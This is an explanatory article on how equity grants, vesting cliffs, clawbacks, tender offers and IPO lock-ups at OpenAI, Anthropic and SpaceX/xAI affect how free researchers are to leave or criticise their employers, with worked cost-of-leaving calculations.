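# How equity pay, vesting and clawback terms hold or free staff at frontier AI companies

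## How frontier AI companies pay their staff in equity

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. They pay their researchers and engineers a cash salary plus equity, which is a share in the company's value, held as stock or as a right to receive stock or profits. For many staff, the equity is worth more than the salary. OpenAI has about 4,000 employees, and its stock pay averages $1.5 million per employee, more than at any tech startup before it, as Fore (2026) reported in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. Fore attributes the figure to competition for AI talent.

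Employees earn this equity over several years, and at a private company they can sell it only when the company arranges a sale. The timing affects how free they are to leave, refuse a piece of work or criticise the employer in public. Researchers with millions still to earn have a reason to stay, and those who have already sold have savings to live on if they leave.

### Options, stock units and OpenAI's profit units

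A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price, which companies normally set at the share's value on the day of the grant. If the share then rises from $10 to $100, the employee can still buy it for $10. If it drops to $5, the employee has no reason to use the option. Options suit young companies, whose shares can rise the most.

A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to deliver a share once stated conditions are met. The employee pays nothing for the share, so the unit keeps some value as long as the company does. *Executive compensation*, a model prospectus text by the law firm Cooley, describes awards with conditions of service (staying in the job), performance or market price. Private companies often add a second condition, that the company must first list its shares or be sold, because otherwise employees would owe tax on shares they could not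 sell.

Anthropic employees other than the co-founders receive Class E common stock, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before listing. This stock carries a vote on a few matters but no economic rights, so it is not a form of pay.

For years, OpenAI gave staff its own form of equity, the profit participation unit (PPU), which was a claim on future profits. Investors in its for-profit subsidiary likewise bought a share of that entity's profits rather than ordinary stock. *OpenAI isn't selling equity*, from Sherwood News, likens the PPU to the profit interest unit, a form of pay more common in partnerships than in technology companies. OpenAI's 2019 terms capped the returns of both employees and investors, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, which quotes them. Its author examined the investors' caps in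 some detail but could not tell how the employees' equity worked. Because the profits were years away, a unit was in practice worth whatever an outside investor would pay for it.

That arrangement ended in 2025. OpenAI had announced in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that it would turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' money. The change took effect on October 28, 2025, when the board's chair, Taylor (2025), announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the recapitalisation was complete. It removed the profit caps, and employees, investors and the nonprofit foundation now all hold regular equity that grows in proportion (Transformer, *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*). Current and former employees and investors together hold 47% of the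 new company and Microsoft holds 27% (Capital Brief, *Microsoft valuation surpasses USD4t as OpenAI completes restructuring*), which leaves about 26% for the foundation. Employees now have shares that any tax adviser knows instead of an instrument that few outsiders could value, but the conversion did not create a market in which to sell them.

### One grant, from offer letter to cash

Suppose a private company offers a researcher 48,000 RSUs over four years. Its shares are worth $100, and for simplicity we assume the price doesn't change. The grant is worth $4.8 million on paper, but she owns none of it on her first day.

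Equity vests when it becomes the employee's own, usually through time worked. In this example, 1,000 units vest for each month of work, but most companies add a cliff, an initial period during which nothing vests. The cliff usually lasts a year, after which the first 25% vests at once, as Walker (2025) explains in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, written for Carta, a firm that keeps share records for private companies. If the employee resigns or loses her job after eleven months, she leaves with none of the units, but a month later she would leave with 12,000, worth $1.2 million.

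Some AI companies have dropped the vesting cliff. OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff that December that it would end it, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a similar change between those dates, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). OpenAI said it wanted new employees to take risks without worrying that they might lose their jobs before any equity vested, according to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025). Walker sees the change as a way to compete with rival labs for the same engineers. Without a cliff, the researcher who leaves after eleven months keeps 11,000 units, but her position in the second, third and fourth years is unchanged.

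After thirty months, 30,000 of the employee's units have vested and 18,000 have not. If she leaves now, she forfeits the 18,000, worth $1.8 million. Forfeiture is the loss of equity under the terms of the grant, most often of unvested equity when an employee leaves. She would normally lose the same units if the company dismissed her. The main exception is acceleration, a term that makes unvested equity vest early after a stated event, such as a sale of the company followed by dismissal.

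Her unvested equity would fall to zero by the end of the fourth year if the company granted her nothing more. But companies usually give existing employees refresher grants, which are new equity with its own vesting period. If she receives 24,000 new units at the end of her second year, when 24,000 of the old ones remain unvested, she again has 48,000 unvested units, as many as on her first day.

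Whether the researcher in the example can sell her vested units depends on where she works. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company, so its staff can sell delivered shares on the stock exchange, except when company rules forbid insiders to trade. A private company may instead hold a tender offer, in which shareholders may sell a limited amount at a set price. In December 2024 the Japanese investor SoftBank offered $210 a share to roughly 400 current and former OpenAI employees, as Goldman (2024) reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees*. Each could sell up to $10 million of vested equity, but only if OpenAI had issued it more than two years earlier. (Goldman's source called the holdings restricted stock units, though PPUs were the usual OpenAI grant at the time.) A two-year wait also applied when staff sold $6.6 billion of stock in October 2025, according to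 MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. Under such a rule, the researcher has $2 million of vested units after twenty months but cannot sell any of them. After thirty months she could sell all $3 million's worth, if the company was holding a sale.

The other way for staff to turn shares into cash is a stock market listing. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI in February 2026, listed in June. Anthropic followed in November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), in a record offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). After a listing, a lock-up stops existing holders from selling some or all of their shares for a period. At SpaceX, less than 5% of the shares could trade at first, and employees were among the holders who had to wait (Axios, *SpaceX jumps despite big stock unlock*, 2026).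 Anthropic let current and former employees, and non-founder directors and officers, sell from the first trading day, up to a cap of 10% of the group's restricted holdings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market*, 2026). More shares become saleable in batches over about a year (MarketWatch, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). The lock-up also covers shares not yet issued under options and RSUs.

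Staff who must wait to sell their shares risk the price dropping first. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, a fall of about a fifth, and anyone still under lock-up could not sell.

Staff also owe tax on their equity. In the United States, the value of an RSU counts as wages when the company delivers the share, and a highly paid Californian can owe around half of it. At that rate, the researcher would keep about $1.5 million of the $3 million. Options are harder to plan for, because exercising one can create a tax bill on the gap between the exercise price and the share's current value, even if the employee has no buyer for the share. *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a guide by the wealth manager Aspiriant, raises questions for staff such as whether to exercise before or after the company goes public, how much cash the tax will take, and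 whether lock-ups will disrupt the timing. Employees who leave face the most difficulty, because option plans commonly give them about three months to exercise their vested options. If they cannot raise the exercise price and the tax in that time, they lose those options.

### Why private companies control the sale

Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX had a public market for its shares before listing, as each had to disclose in its registration statement (for SpaceX, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)). Employees of a private company who want to sell shares must find their own buyers, and their stock agreements usually forbid transfers without the company's consent or give the company the first right to buy. Companies set such terms partly because US securities law limits the resale of unregistered shares and imposes public reporting on companies with too many shareholders.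 Managers also prefer to know who owns the company, keep rivals from buying in, and prevent isolated sales from disrupting the share price.

The same control lets the company decide who can sell. OpenAI's earlier tender offers made it harder for former employees to take part and penalised those who had joined competitors, according to Goldman. After criticism, OpenAI told staff in June 2024 that current and former employees would participate equally. In the December sale, however, current employees still came first. Holders were eligible to sell $2 billion of stock, but SoftBank had agreed to buy only $1.6 billion. Current employees could each count on selling the full $10 million, while OpenAI guaranteed former employees only $2 million each. Even so, Goldman noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI years earlier and co-founded its competitor Anthropic,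 appeared to qualify.

### Losing what has already vested

Employees routinely forfeit unvested equity when they leave, and a recruit who reads her offer letter knows this. In a clawback, the company takes back pay or equity that the employee has already received or vested. Clawbacks are unusual for ordinary staff at technology companies, because both sides regard vested equity as payment for work already done, and recruits would value an offer less if the company could later undo it.

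Where such a term exists, it may let the company cancel vested units without payment or buy them back at a token price. The trigger might be joining a competitor or refusing to sign exit papers. Those papers often contain a release of claims, in which the employee gives up the right to sue the employer, and sometimes a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, even truthfully. OpenAI's exit agreements put vested equity at risk in this way until 2024. Such a power can matter even if the company never uses it. An employee with $3 million of vested units that she has not yet had a chance to sell has to consider how much of that money she might lose by making a public statement.

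### Two opposite effects

Equity gives employees both a reason to stay and the means to leave. An employee who leaves gives up her unvested equity, but she can sell whatever vested equity the company allows her to and use the money to cover a year without work, a lower salary elsewhere or a lawyer's fees. A single grant can have both effects at once, and the balance between them shifts each month as units vest and refresher grants arrive.

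An employee may have vested equity that she cannot yet sell or that the company can cancel. How strongly it discourages her from leaving depends largely on how the company treats former staff. If they can sell later on the same terms as current staff, she loses little by leaving, because she keeps the equity and only has to wait to sell it. If the company can exclude them from sales or cancel their units, the equity discourages her from leaving almost as much as if it had never vested.

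Employers know and say that equity helps them keep staff. Cooley's model text, for example, calls equity awards "an important retention tool". But employers also have to recruit, and a company that drops its vesting cliff or holds regular tender offers gives up some of its hold on staff to attract new people. Rival employers can offer a make-whole grant, which is equity or cash that replaces what a recruit forfeits by leaving the old job. This grant usually vests over time as well, which gives the recruit a reason to stay at the new company. It doesn't help a researcher who wants to move to a university or a nonprofit, or to stop working on AI. Governments may also want to employ these people or direct their work, but they have no shares to offer.

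## Calculating what a researcher loses by leaving

A researcher who resigns gives up the equity that would have vested if she had stayed. Her offer letter is a poor guide to what that equity is worth today. The share price has moved since she signed it, some of the equity is years away, and she might not have stayed long enough to receive all of it. A new employer may also cover part of the loss. A short formula puts these things together:

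cost of leaving = p₁V₁/(1 + r) + p₂V₂/(1 + r)² + … − M

V₁ is the value of the equity due to vest at the end of the next year, V₂ is the value of the equity due a year later, and so on. Each p is the chance that she would still be at the company to receive that year's equity. The discount rate, r, accounts for the wait. At 10% a year, $1 million due in a year is worth about $909,000 today. M is the value today of any make-whole grant.

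If the researcher has decided to leave next year, she should count only the equity that vests before then, since she will forfeit the rest either way. If she thinks the company may dismiss her, she should lower each p. If vesting depends on a target as well as on time worked, p has to include the chance of hitting the target.

Elon Musk's pay is an extreme case. In January 2026 SpaceX granted him a billion restricted shares, which vest only if the company reaches a series of market values and founds a colony of a million people on Mars while he still works there. At $135 a share, the price SpaceX expected for its listing, they would be worth $135 billion. But the company judged the colony improbable and had recorded no expense for the award by the end of March, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Most researchers' equity depends only on time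 worked, so for them p is mainly a guess about their own plans.

### A worked example

For example, suppose a researcher received 100,000 RSUs when the shares were worth $40 each, for a total of $4 million, vesting in four equal yearly parts. After two years, the share price has doubled to $80. Her 50,000 vested units are now worth $4 million, and so are the 50,000 unvested units. If she leaves now, she loses the unvested units, which are worth as much as the whole grant was when she joined.

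If she stays, $2 million will vest at the end of each of the next two years. At a 10% discount rate, the first $2 million is worth $1.82 million today and the second $1.65 million, for a total of $3.47 million. This assumes the share price stays at $80 and she is certain to stay. If there is a 10% chance each year that she will quit or lose her job before the vesting date, the cost of leaving drops to $2.98 million. With a 20% discount rate and no such risk, the cost would be $3.06 million.

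The table changes one or two things at a time and keeps the 10% rate. The refresher grant is worth $2 million at today's price and vests in equal parts over four years.

| Situation | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|
| Price $80, no new grants | $3.47 million |
| Price falls to $40 | $1.74 million |
| Price rises to $160 | $6.94 million |
| Price $80, with the refresher grant | $5.06 million |
| Price $80, rival pays $3 million at once | $0.47 million |
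| Price $80, rival grants $3 million vesting over four years | $1.09 million |
| Price $80, with the refresher grant, rival pays $3 million at once | $2.06 million |

A rising share price makes staff more expensive to poach, even if their employer does nothing. The company promised this researcher $1 million of equity a year, but a rival now has to replace $2 million a year. When the price falls, staff become cheaper to poach, and the company may have to make new grants to keep them.

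Stock options magnify both effects. Suppose that instead of RSUs, the researcher held 100,000 options with an exercise price of $40. At a share price of $80, her unvested half would be worth $2 million, because each option yields the $40 difference. At $160 it would be worth $6 million, three times as much. At $40, she would lose only the chance to profit if the price recovered.

The refresher grant in the table raises the cost of leaving by $1.58 million, less than its $2 million face value because most of it arrives late. Refresher grants have their main effect when the company repeats them. Without new grants, the researcher's cost of leaving would fall to $1.82 million after another year and to nothing a year later. If the company grants her $2 million every year, she eventually has four overlapping grants. Just after each new one arrives, she has $5 million unvested, worth $4.15 million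 at the 10% rate. If the grants and the price hold steady, that figure is the same every year, so waiting another year doesn't reduce what she would lose by leaving.

A make-whole grant can almost cancel the loss, but its terms matter as much as its size. If the rival's $3 million vests over four years, it is worth only $2.38 million today. She would also have to judge how likely she is to last four years in a job she has not tried, and whether the new company's shares are as safe as the old one's.

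### Why the same sum weighs less on the rich

Losing $3.47 million would change most people's lives, but a researcher with $40 million might hardly notice. Economists often model this difference with logarithmic utility, which assumes that each doubling of a person's wealth adds the same amount to her well-being. On this scale, the value of unvested equity to a researcher is the natural logarithm of her wealth with the equity divided by her wealth without it, so equity that doubles her wealth has a value of 0.69.

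| Wealth without the equity | Wealth with it | Multiple | Gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $3.97 million | 7.9 | 2.07 |
| $4 million | $7.47 million | 1.9 | 0.62 |
| $40 million | $43.47 million | 1.1 | 0.08 |

By this measure, the same equity matters about 25 times as much to the person with $0.5 million as to the person with $40 million. The richer person would need about $278 million of unvested equity to have an equally strong reason to stay.

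Many staff at frontier AI companies are now closer to the bottom of that table than to the top. Wilson (2026) reported in *AI liquidity* that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026. Anthropic had around 5,300 employees in September, and its November listing left up to 2,800 of them with holdings above $10 million and made about 600 early employees worth more than $100 million, according to outside estimates in Cameron (2026), *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that roughly 400 current and former SpaceX employees had stakes above $100 million after that company's listing. The Anthropic estimates come from a model and describe paper wealth on one day. If they include unvested equity, they also overstate how independent these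 employees are, since anyone who left would forfeit that part.

A large rise in the share price doesn't necessarily make it easier to leave. Suppose the researcher in the example has no wealth except her vested shares. At $80 a share, she has $4 million and would lose $3.47 million by leaving. At $160, she has $8 million and would lose $6.94 million. The ratio is the same, so the loss on the logarithmic scale is still 0.62. A tax that takes half of both amounts wouldn't change the ratio either.

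The score does fall with time. With the price at $80 throughout, her unvested equity scores 1.25 after one year of work, when she owns $2 million of shares and has $6 million still to vest. It scores 0.62 after two years and 0.26 after three. Refresher grants slow this decline, but a grant of the same size each year counts for a little less each time because her savings keep growing. A company therefore has to keep increasing the grants to hold a long-serving employee as tightly as a new one.

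These calculations treat vested shares as wealth she can use. If she cannot sell them, or if the company can cancel them, she is poorer than the table suggests, and losing the unvested equity would matter more to her.

### What the formula misses

Some people work at these companies for reasons other than money, and Anthropic tries to hire such people. Its interviewers reportedly ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Fore, citing an Axios report, adds that chief executive Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that such large sums could make it harder to keep employees committed to the mission. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, that they had answered that they would not welcome the stock becoming worthless. An interview answer is weak evidence of what someone would do with millions at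 stake, since candidates can guess what the interviewer hopes to hear.

Commitment to a mission can also lead a researcher either to stay or to leave. If she thinks the company is doing good, she may stay even when the formula shows that she would lose little money by leaving. If she comes to think it is doing harm, she may leave despite a financial loss that looks absurd on paper.

The logarithmic scale is also a poor fit for people who plan to give their money away. Amodei and his six co-founders have committed to giving away 80% of their wealth, according to Fore. The tenth million matters less than the first to someone buying a bigger house, but it may do nearly as much good as the first when it funds malaria nets or safety research, because the money goes to other people whose needs are far from met. A donor with $40 million might therefore feel the loss of $3.47 million almost in full.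 The company would then have more hold over its most altruistic rich employees than over its selfish ones.

The formula counts only equity that the company has already granted, but a researcher who expects generous refresher grants will lose those too. It also ignores any difference in salary, which matters a good deal if she is moving to a university. She may value her unvested units far above the market price because she expects the share price to triple, or well below it because her job and most of her savings already depend on the same company.

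Finally, the formula compares leaving today with staying for years, but an employee can also wait a short time and then leave. If $500,000 vests next month, it makes sense to wait a month, and under quarterly vesting the next payment is never more than three months away. She might keep putting off leaving without ever deciding to stay. An employee who has taken on a mortgage or school fees expecting those payments is less free to leave.

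### Cliffs, expiring options and repayable bonuses

The cost of leaving usually shrinks gradually, but some contracts make it drop by a large amount in a single day.

If the 100,000-unit grant had a one-year cliff, the researcher who left the day before it would give up 25,000 units, worth $1 million at the original price of $40. With monthly vesting and no cliff, she would give up about 2,083 units for that last month, worth about $83,000. Few people would turn down $1 million for a few more weeks at work, and those who do probably want badly to leave. Jacob Coxon, whose case is covered later with other departures, left before his cliff.

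Some of SpaceX's RSUs have a one-year cliff, when 20% or 25% vests, and others have a six-month cliff, when 12.5% vests. Some of its options have a two-year cliff and take six years to vest in full.

SpaceX has also used a late cliff to keep particular people. In October 2025 it gave its president, Gwynne Shotwell, a special grant of 3.5 million options with an exercise price of $42.40, partly to retain her. The company disclosed that none of them vest until September 30, 2027, when 20% vest, and that the rest vest monthly until September 2031. At the $135 listing price, leaving the day before the cliff would cost her about $66 million. After that, each further month she stayed would be worth about $5.5 million. The chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, received a much smaller grant on the same schedule.

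Leaving can also put vested stock options at risk, because leavers commonly have only a short time to exercise them. Employees who stay can often wait for years; SpaceX's options last up to ten years from the grant date. The average exercise price of the options that Anthropic employees held before the listing was $2.91, according to Cameron, and the shares listed at $83. Suppose someone with 100,000 vested options on those terms had to exercise them within three months of leaving. Exercising them would cost $291,000. If the tax authorities treated the gain of about $8 million as pay and took half, she would need another $4 million in cash. (Some options get more favorable tax treatment.) If she could neither borrow the money nor raise it by selling some of the shares, she would lose the whole $8 million, and the formula would have to include that loss as well as the unvested equity.

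Even if she can pay, she has to commit a large sum to one company's shares at a time she did not choose. Colleagues who stay can keep their money in the bank and see what happens to the price. Some companies give leavers several years to exercise their options, which removes most of this disadvantage without changing the vesting schedule.

Cash bonuses can have the same effect as unvested equity if employees must repay them when they leave early. Suppose the researcher receives a $1 million signing bonus and must repay all of it if she leaves within two years. This adds $1 million to the cost of leaving throughout that period. If the repayment instead falls evenly each month, she owes $500,000 if she leaves after one year. Some places limit such repayment terms by law.

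A company could instead pay the same $1 million in instalments over two years. She would have as much to lose by leaving, but would never have to repay money she had already spent. Tax can make repaying an upfront bonus even harder. If about half of the bonus was taken in tax and the employer demands the full amount back, she has to repay $1 million after receiving about $500,000, and then try to recover the difference from the tax authorities.

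### How employers change the sum

Competition for AI researchers in 2025 pushed employers to change nearly every term in the formula. Meta raised M. That June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on his brother Jack's podcast that Meta had offered members of his team signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told his staff that Altman was exaggerating, that only a few people in senior roles had offers around that size, and that the money was not all a signing bonus.

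The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million, of which up to $100 million might be paid in the first year. Bloomberg reported that Ruoming Pang, who had led the team building Apple's AI models, received a package worth more than $200 million over several years, and that much of the pay in such packages depended on staying for years and meeting performance targets.

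Those conditions matter more than the headline figures, because no researcher could take $250 million from Meta and leave the next day. Suppose that Deitke did receive $100 million in his first year and that the other $150 million was due in equal parts over the following three. If he left after one year, he would give up about $124 million at the 10% discount rate. On the logarithmic scale, that loss would score 0.81 if he had $100 million and no other wealth, compared with 0.62 for the researcher in the worked example. By this measure, he would be harder to hire away than she is, even though he would be among the richest 24-year-olds in the world.

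The sums are also less surprising given the earlier calculation, in which it took $278 million to hold a person with $40 million as firmly as $3.47 million holds a person with $0.5 million. Researchers who are already rich are expensive to recruit and then to retain.

OpenAI responded by increasing what its staff would lose by leaving. In August 2025 it awarded special bonuses to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, Alex Heath reported in The Verge. The bonuses ranged from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million for the most sought-after researchers, and the company would pay them quarterly over two years. A researcher awarded $2 million would receive $250,000 each quarter, leaving $1 million still to be paid after one year and nothing after two. A bonus like this is quick to arrange and gives people a reason to stay through a difficult period, but the company needs another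 incentive when the payments end.

A few months later OpenAI removed its vesting cliff, which it had already shortened to six months, so the newest staff lose less money by leaving. With monthly vesting, a recruit who left after five months would forfeit $3.58 million of the 100,000-unit grant at its original price of $40, instead of the full $4 million. Both changes make sense if the company was more worried about losing experienced researchers than new recruits.

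Other companies have changed the conditions that affect p, the chance that the equity will ever vest. In 2023, employees of X, the social network that xAI bought in March 2025, received RSUs that would vest only if the company listed its shares or changed ownership. The company dropped that condition in 2025, at an additional cost of $588 million, according to SpaceX. In January 2026 SpaceX also changed the condition on 4 million of Johnsen's options, from growth in free cash flow (the cash left over after investment) to a measure of earnings that excludes some large costs. He received no new options, but the change may have made the existing ones more likely to vest.

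SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 shows what can happen to unvested equity when a company is sold. Each xAI option or RSU became 0.1433 of a SpaceX one, a ratio that predates SpaceX's five-for-one share split. Options kept their vesting conditions and unvested RSUs became SpaceX RSUs, so the sale itself did not accelerate anyone's vesting. Holders of vested options and RSUs could instead take $75.46 in cash for each xAI share.

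Some of xAI's customers held warrants, which are rights to buy shares, with an acceleration clause. Under that clause, the merger turned even their unvested warrants into fully vested SpaceX stock. Ordinary employees rarely have such a clause.

The merger also shows how a listing can give employees with unvested shares more reason to stay. The cash price of $75.46 valued SpaceX at about $105 a share after the split. By June the company expected to list at $135. At that price, an xAI employee's unvested RSU had gained 28% in four months, and she would lose that gain by leaving.

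Companies can make cash vest too. One SpaceX programme let participants take 80% of their yearly long-term award as options vesting over six years, or as RSUs or cash vesting over five. Shotwell was eligible and chose options. Cash due in five years holds an employee much as shares do, and the hold doesn't weaken when the share price falls.

### Measuring unvested equity across a company

Outsiders can rarely see an individual researcher's contract, but a listed company must publish its unrecognised stock compensation cost, which gives some idea of the total across its staff. Under US accounting rules, a company estimates the value of each grant on the day it makes it, then records that amount as an expense over the period in which the employee earns it. The unrecognised cost is the part not yet recorded. SpaceX had $4.84 billion of it at the end of 2025 and expected to record it over an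 average of 3.2 years.

If the share price has risen, this figure understates what staff would lose, because it keeps each grant at its original value. For the researcher with 100,000 RSUs, the unrecognised cost after two years is $2 million (50,000 units at the original $40), but she would forfeit $4 million.

At SpaceX the gap is much wider. At the end of 2025, employees held 109 million RSUs worth $4.4 billion when granted, an average of $40.49 each. At the listing price of $135, the same RSUs would be worth $14.7 billion. Staff also held about 98 million options that they could not yet exercise. Their average exercise price works out at roughly $18, so at the listing price they would be worth another $11.5 billion. If all the RSUs are counted as unvested, the total is about $26 billion, more than five times the cost in the accounts. Some of this equity will have vested between December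 and the listing, but the company was also making new grants in those months.

Vesting cliffs create a smaller distortion. A company usually records the expense of a grant steadily as the employee works, even during a first year in which nothing vests. After eleven months, it may have expensed almost a quarter of a grant that the employee would still forfeit in full by leaving.

The figure covers all SpaceX employees and doesn't separate the researchers who came from xAI from everyone else. SpaceX expensed $1.95 billion in stock pay in 2025, including $859 million for research and development, but that category also covers work on rockets and satellites. The company-wide total can show whether equity's hold on the whole workforce is growing or shrinking, but not how many people could afford to leave.

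Anthropic's staff have far more at stake in total. Before the listing, they held about 1.8 billion options and more than 1.1 billion other equity awards, according to Cameron, who took the numbers from the company's registration documents. At the listing price of $83, these were worth nearly $250 billion, an average of about $44 million for each of its 5,300 employees. Early staff hold very cheap options, which raise that average far above what a typical recent recruit would have.

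The count includes both vested and unvested awards, so it is an upper limit on what employees would forfeit by leaving. Even if only a quarter of the awards were unvested, employees would have stood to lose about $59 billion in total, more than twice the estimate for SpaceX, or about $11 million per employee.

People do give up equity on this scale. During 2025, SpaceX and the companies it later absorbed cancelled 24 million RSUs, worth about $800 million when granted, along with 20 million options and 42 million restricted shares. Companies cancel unvested awards when their holders leave, but they can also do so for other reasons, and SpaceX does not give a breakdown. The cancelled RSUs were about one in eight of the combined total of 110 million outstanding at the start of the year and 74 million granted during it.

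## Working out how much equity can be turned into cash, and when

Vested equity makes a researcher freer to leave only if she can sell it. Someone with $4 million of vested shares in a private company may be less able to afford a year without work than a colleague with $200,000 in the bank. Six questions show how much cash a holding can provide, and how soon:

- Who may sell? A company can open a sale to all its staff or only to some of them.
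- How long must they have held the equity? OpenAI, for example, has required two years.
- How much may each person sell? The cap may be a sum of money or a percentage of what the person holds.
- At what price? In a tender offer, the company and the buyers agree on a price in advance. After a listing, it changes by the minute.
- Who buys? Outside investors stop when they have as much as they want, and a company buying its own shares stops when it has spent its budget.
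- Can former staff sell on the same terms? If they can't, anyone who wants cash has a reason to stay until the next sale.

A seller gets the value of her eligible shares or the cap, whichever is lower, before tax and any exercise price. She gets less if the buyers don't want all the shares on offer.

After two years, the researcher with 100,000 RSUs had $4 million of vested units, at $80 each. A $10 million cap wouldn't affect her, and under a two-year rule she could now sell them all. But suppose she also received a refresher grant a year ago, and $500,000 of it has vested. If the two years run separately for each grant, she must wait another year to sell those units. If she received a new grant every year, she would always own some equity she couldn't sell.

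### OpenAI's sales of October 2025 and August 2026

By June 2026, OpenAI had completed at least eight share sales in five years, which paid its employees more than $9 billion, according to Wilson. Most of that came from one sale in October 2025, when staff sold $6.6 billion of shares to outside investors. The $14 billion total for OpenAI and Anthropic also includes sales by early investors.

That sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion, the figure reported at the time. Some later articles give $400 billion, which spread with summaries of a May 2026 Wall Street Journal report. *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (Smalera, 2026) traces both numbers and describes who sold. More than 600 current and former employees took part. OpenAI had raised the cap on sales from $10 million to $30 million per person, and about 75 people reached it.

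Those 75 people therefore received about $2.25 billion, a third of the money and $1.5 billion more than the old cap would have allowed. The others sold about $8 million each on average. If tax took half, someone who sold the full $30 million kept $15 million. On the logarithmic scale, losing the $3.47 million of unvested equity in the earlier example would score 0.21 for a person with $15 million, compared with 0.62 for the researcher with $4 million. But people who reach a $30 million cap probably have far more than $3.47 million still to vest, so the sale may have reduced their incentive to stay by less than these scores suggest.

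Smalera argues that companies now use tender offers as a form of pay. A high cap mainly benefits the people whom rivals most want to hire, and a company that holds regular sales can offer its staff cash without waiting for a listing. He also gives a simpler explanation, that people who joined OpenAI in 2018 had waited a long time for a return and the company had not listed. Both explanations could be true. Smalera writes for Augment, which sells data and brokerage services for private shares and so has an interest in the growth of such sales. Still, the higher cap fits his argument, because $10 million each would have been plenty if OpenAI had only wanted to give most long-serving staff some cash.

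In August 2026 OpenAI held another sale, in which it bought about $7 billion of shares itself. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* cites a Bloomberg report that current and former employees sold at a valuation of $852 billion. Buyers in earlier sales had included SoftBank and the venture capital firm Thrive Capital. The August sale raised the total that OpenAI staff had received to about $16 billion.

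A company that buys its employees' shares itself doesn't need to find an investor, but it has to use its own cash. OpenAI could afford its August buyback because it had raised $122 billion in March, and the buyback cost about 6% of that. A company short of money could not make the same offer, and its staff would probably want cash most when the company was in trouble.

The $852 billion valuation includes the $122 billion OpenAI raised. Wilson reported in June that the company was planning a sale at $730 billion, its March valuation before that money was added, so the two figures describe the same share price. Between the October 2025 sale and the sale ten months later, OpenAI's valuation rose by 70%, but part of that rise was investors' cash, for which it issued new shares. The price of each share rose by about 46%, or somewhat less if the company issued other shares in between. An employee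 who kept $1 million of shares at the first sale could have sold them for about $1.46 million at the second.

Both sales included former employees, whom OpenAI had once had the power to exclude.

### Anthropic's tender offer and the staff who kept their shares

Anthropic has held fewer sales. Wilson dates its first buyback to May 2025, after investors had valued the company at $58 billion. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company was planning another sale, open to some employees, at a valuation of at least $350 billion before new investment. Anthropic completed the sale in April at a $350 billion valuation. Smalera writes that staff reportedly chose to keep much of their equity and sold less than investors wanted to buy.

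Keeping their equity does not necessarily show that staff were loyal, even at a company that tries to hire people who care about its mission. Staff who cared only about money also had good reason to keep it, because a listing was likely and they could expect a higher price. In November the company listed at $83 a share, which valued its 13.4 billion outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion. New shares account for only a small part of the increase in the company's value, so the equity that employees kept more than doubled in value, though they could not sell all of it at once.

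Some employees may have kept their shares for other reasons. Those who sold in 2025 may not have needed more cash, and anyone planning to give to charity can often save tax in the United States by donating shares instead of selling them and donating the cash. An employee who distrusted the company's leadership but expected its products to sell well would also have kept her shares.

An employee normally still owns her vested shares after she resigns, so keeping them doesn't mean she will stay in the job. Selling them isn't proof of disloyalty either, because her salary and unvested equity already depend on one company, and a financial adviser would tell even the most committed employee to put some of her savings elsewhere.

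The low sales suggest that most staff were not desperate for cash and trusted the company to let them sell later. Someone who feared that Anthropic would cancel her shares or exclude her from future sales would have sold as much as she could. Measuring loyalty would require comparing people who expected the same return, to see whether those who planned to stay kept more shares than those who planned to leave.

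Keeping shares can still affect how someone behaves. An employee who sold everything in April would lose nothing if a safety scandal hurt the company in June, but one who kept $10 million of stock might lose half of it. She could still leave, but she would have a financial reason to hope the scandal never became public, even after she left.

### How much Anthropic's staff hold

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Its staff held about $232 billion of equity, according to a widely quoted estimate that multiplies the awards in the final prospectus by the offer price (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion*, 2026).

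| | Number of shares | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 1,774,342,693 | $147.3 billion |
| RSUs | 1,026,660,010 | $85.2 billion |
| Total | 2,801,002,703 | $232.5 billion |
| Cost of exercising the options, at an average of $2.91 | | −$5.2 billion |
| Total after exercise | | $227.3 billion |

The earlier figure of nearly $250 billion used slightly higher counts from a previous version of the filing.

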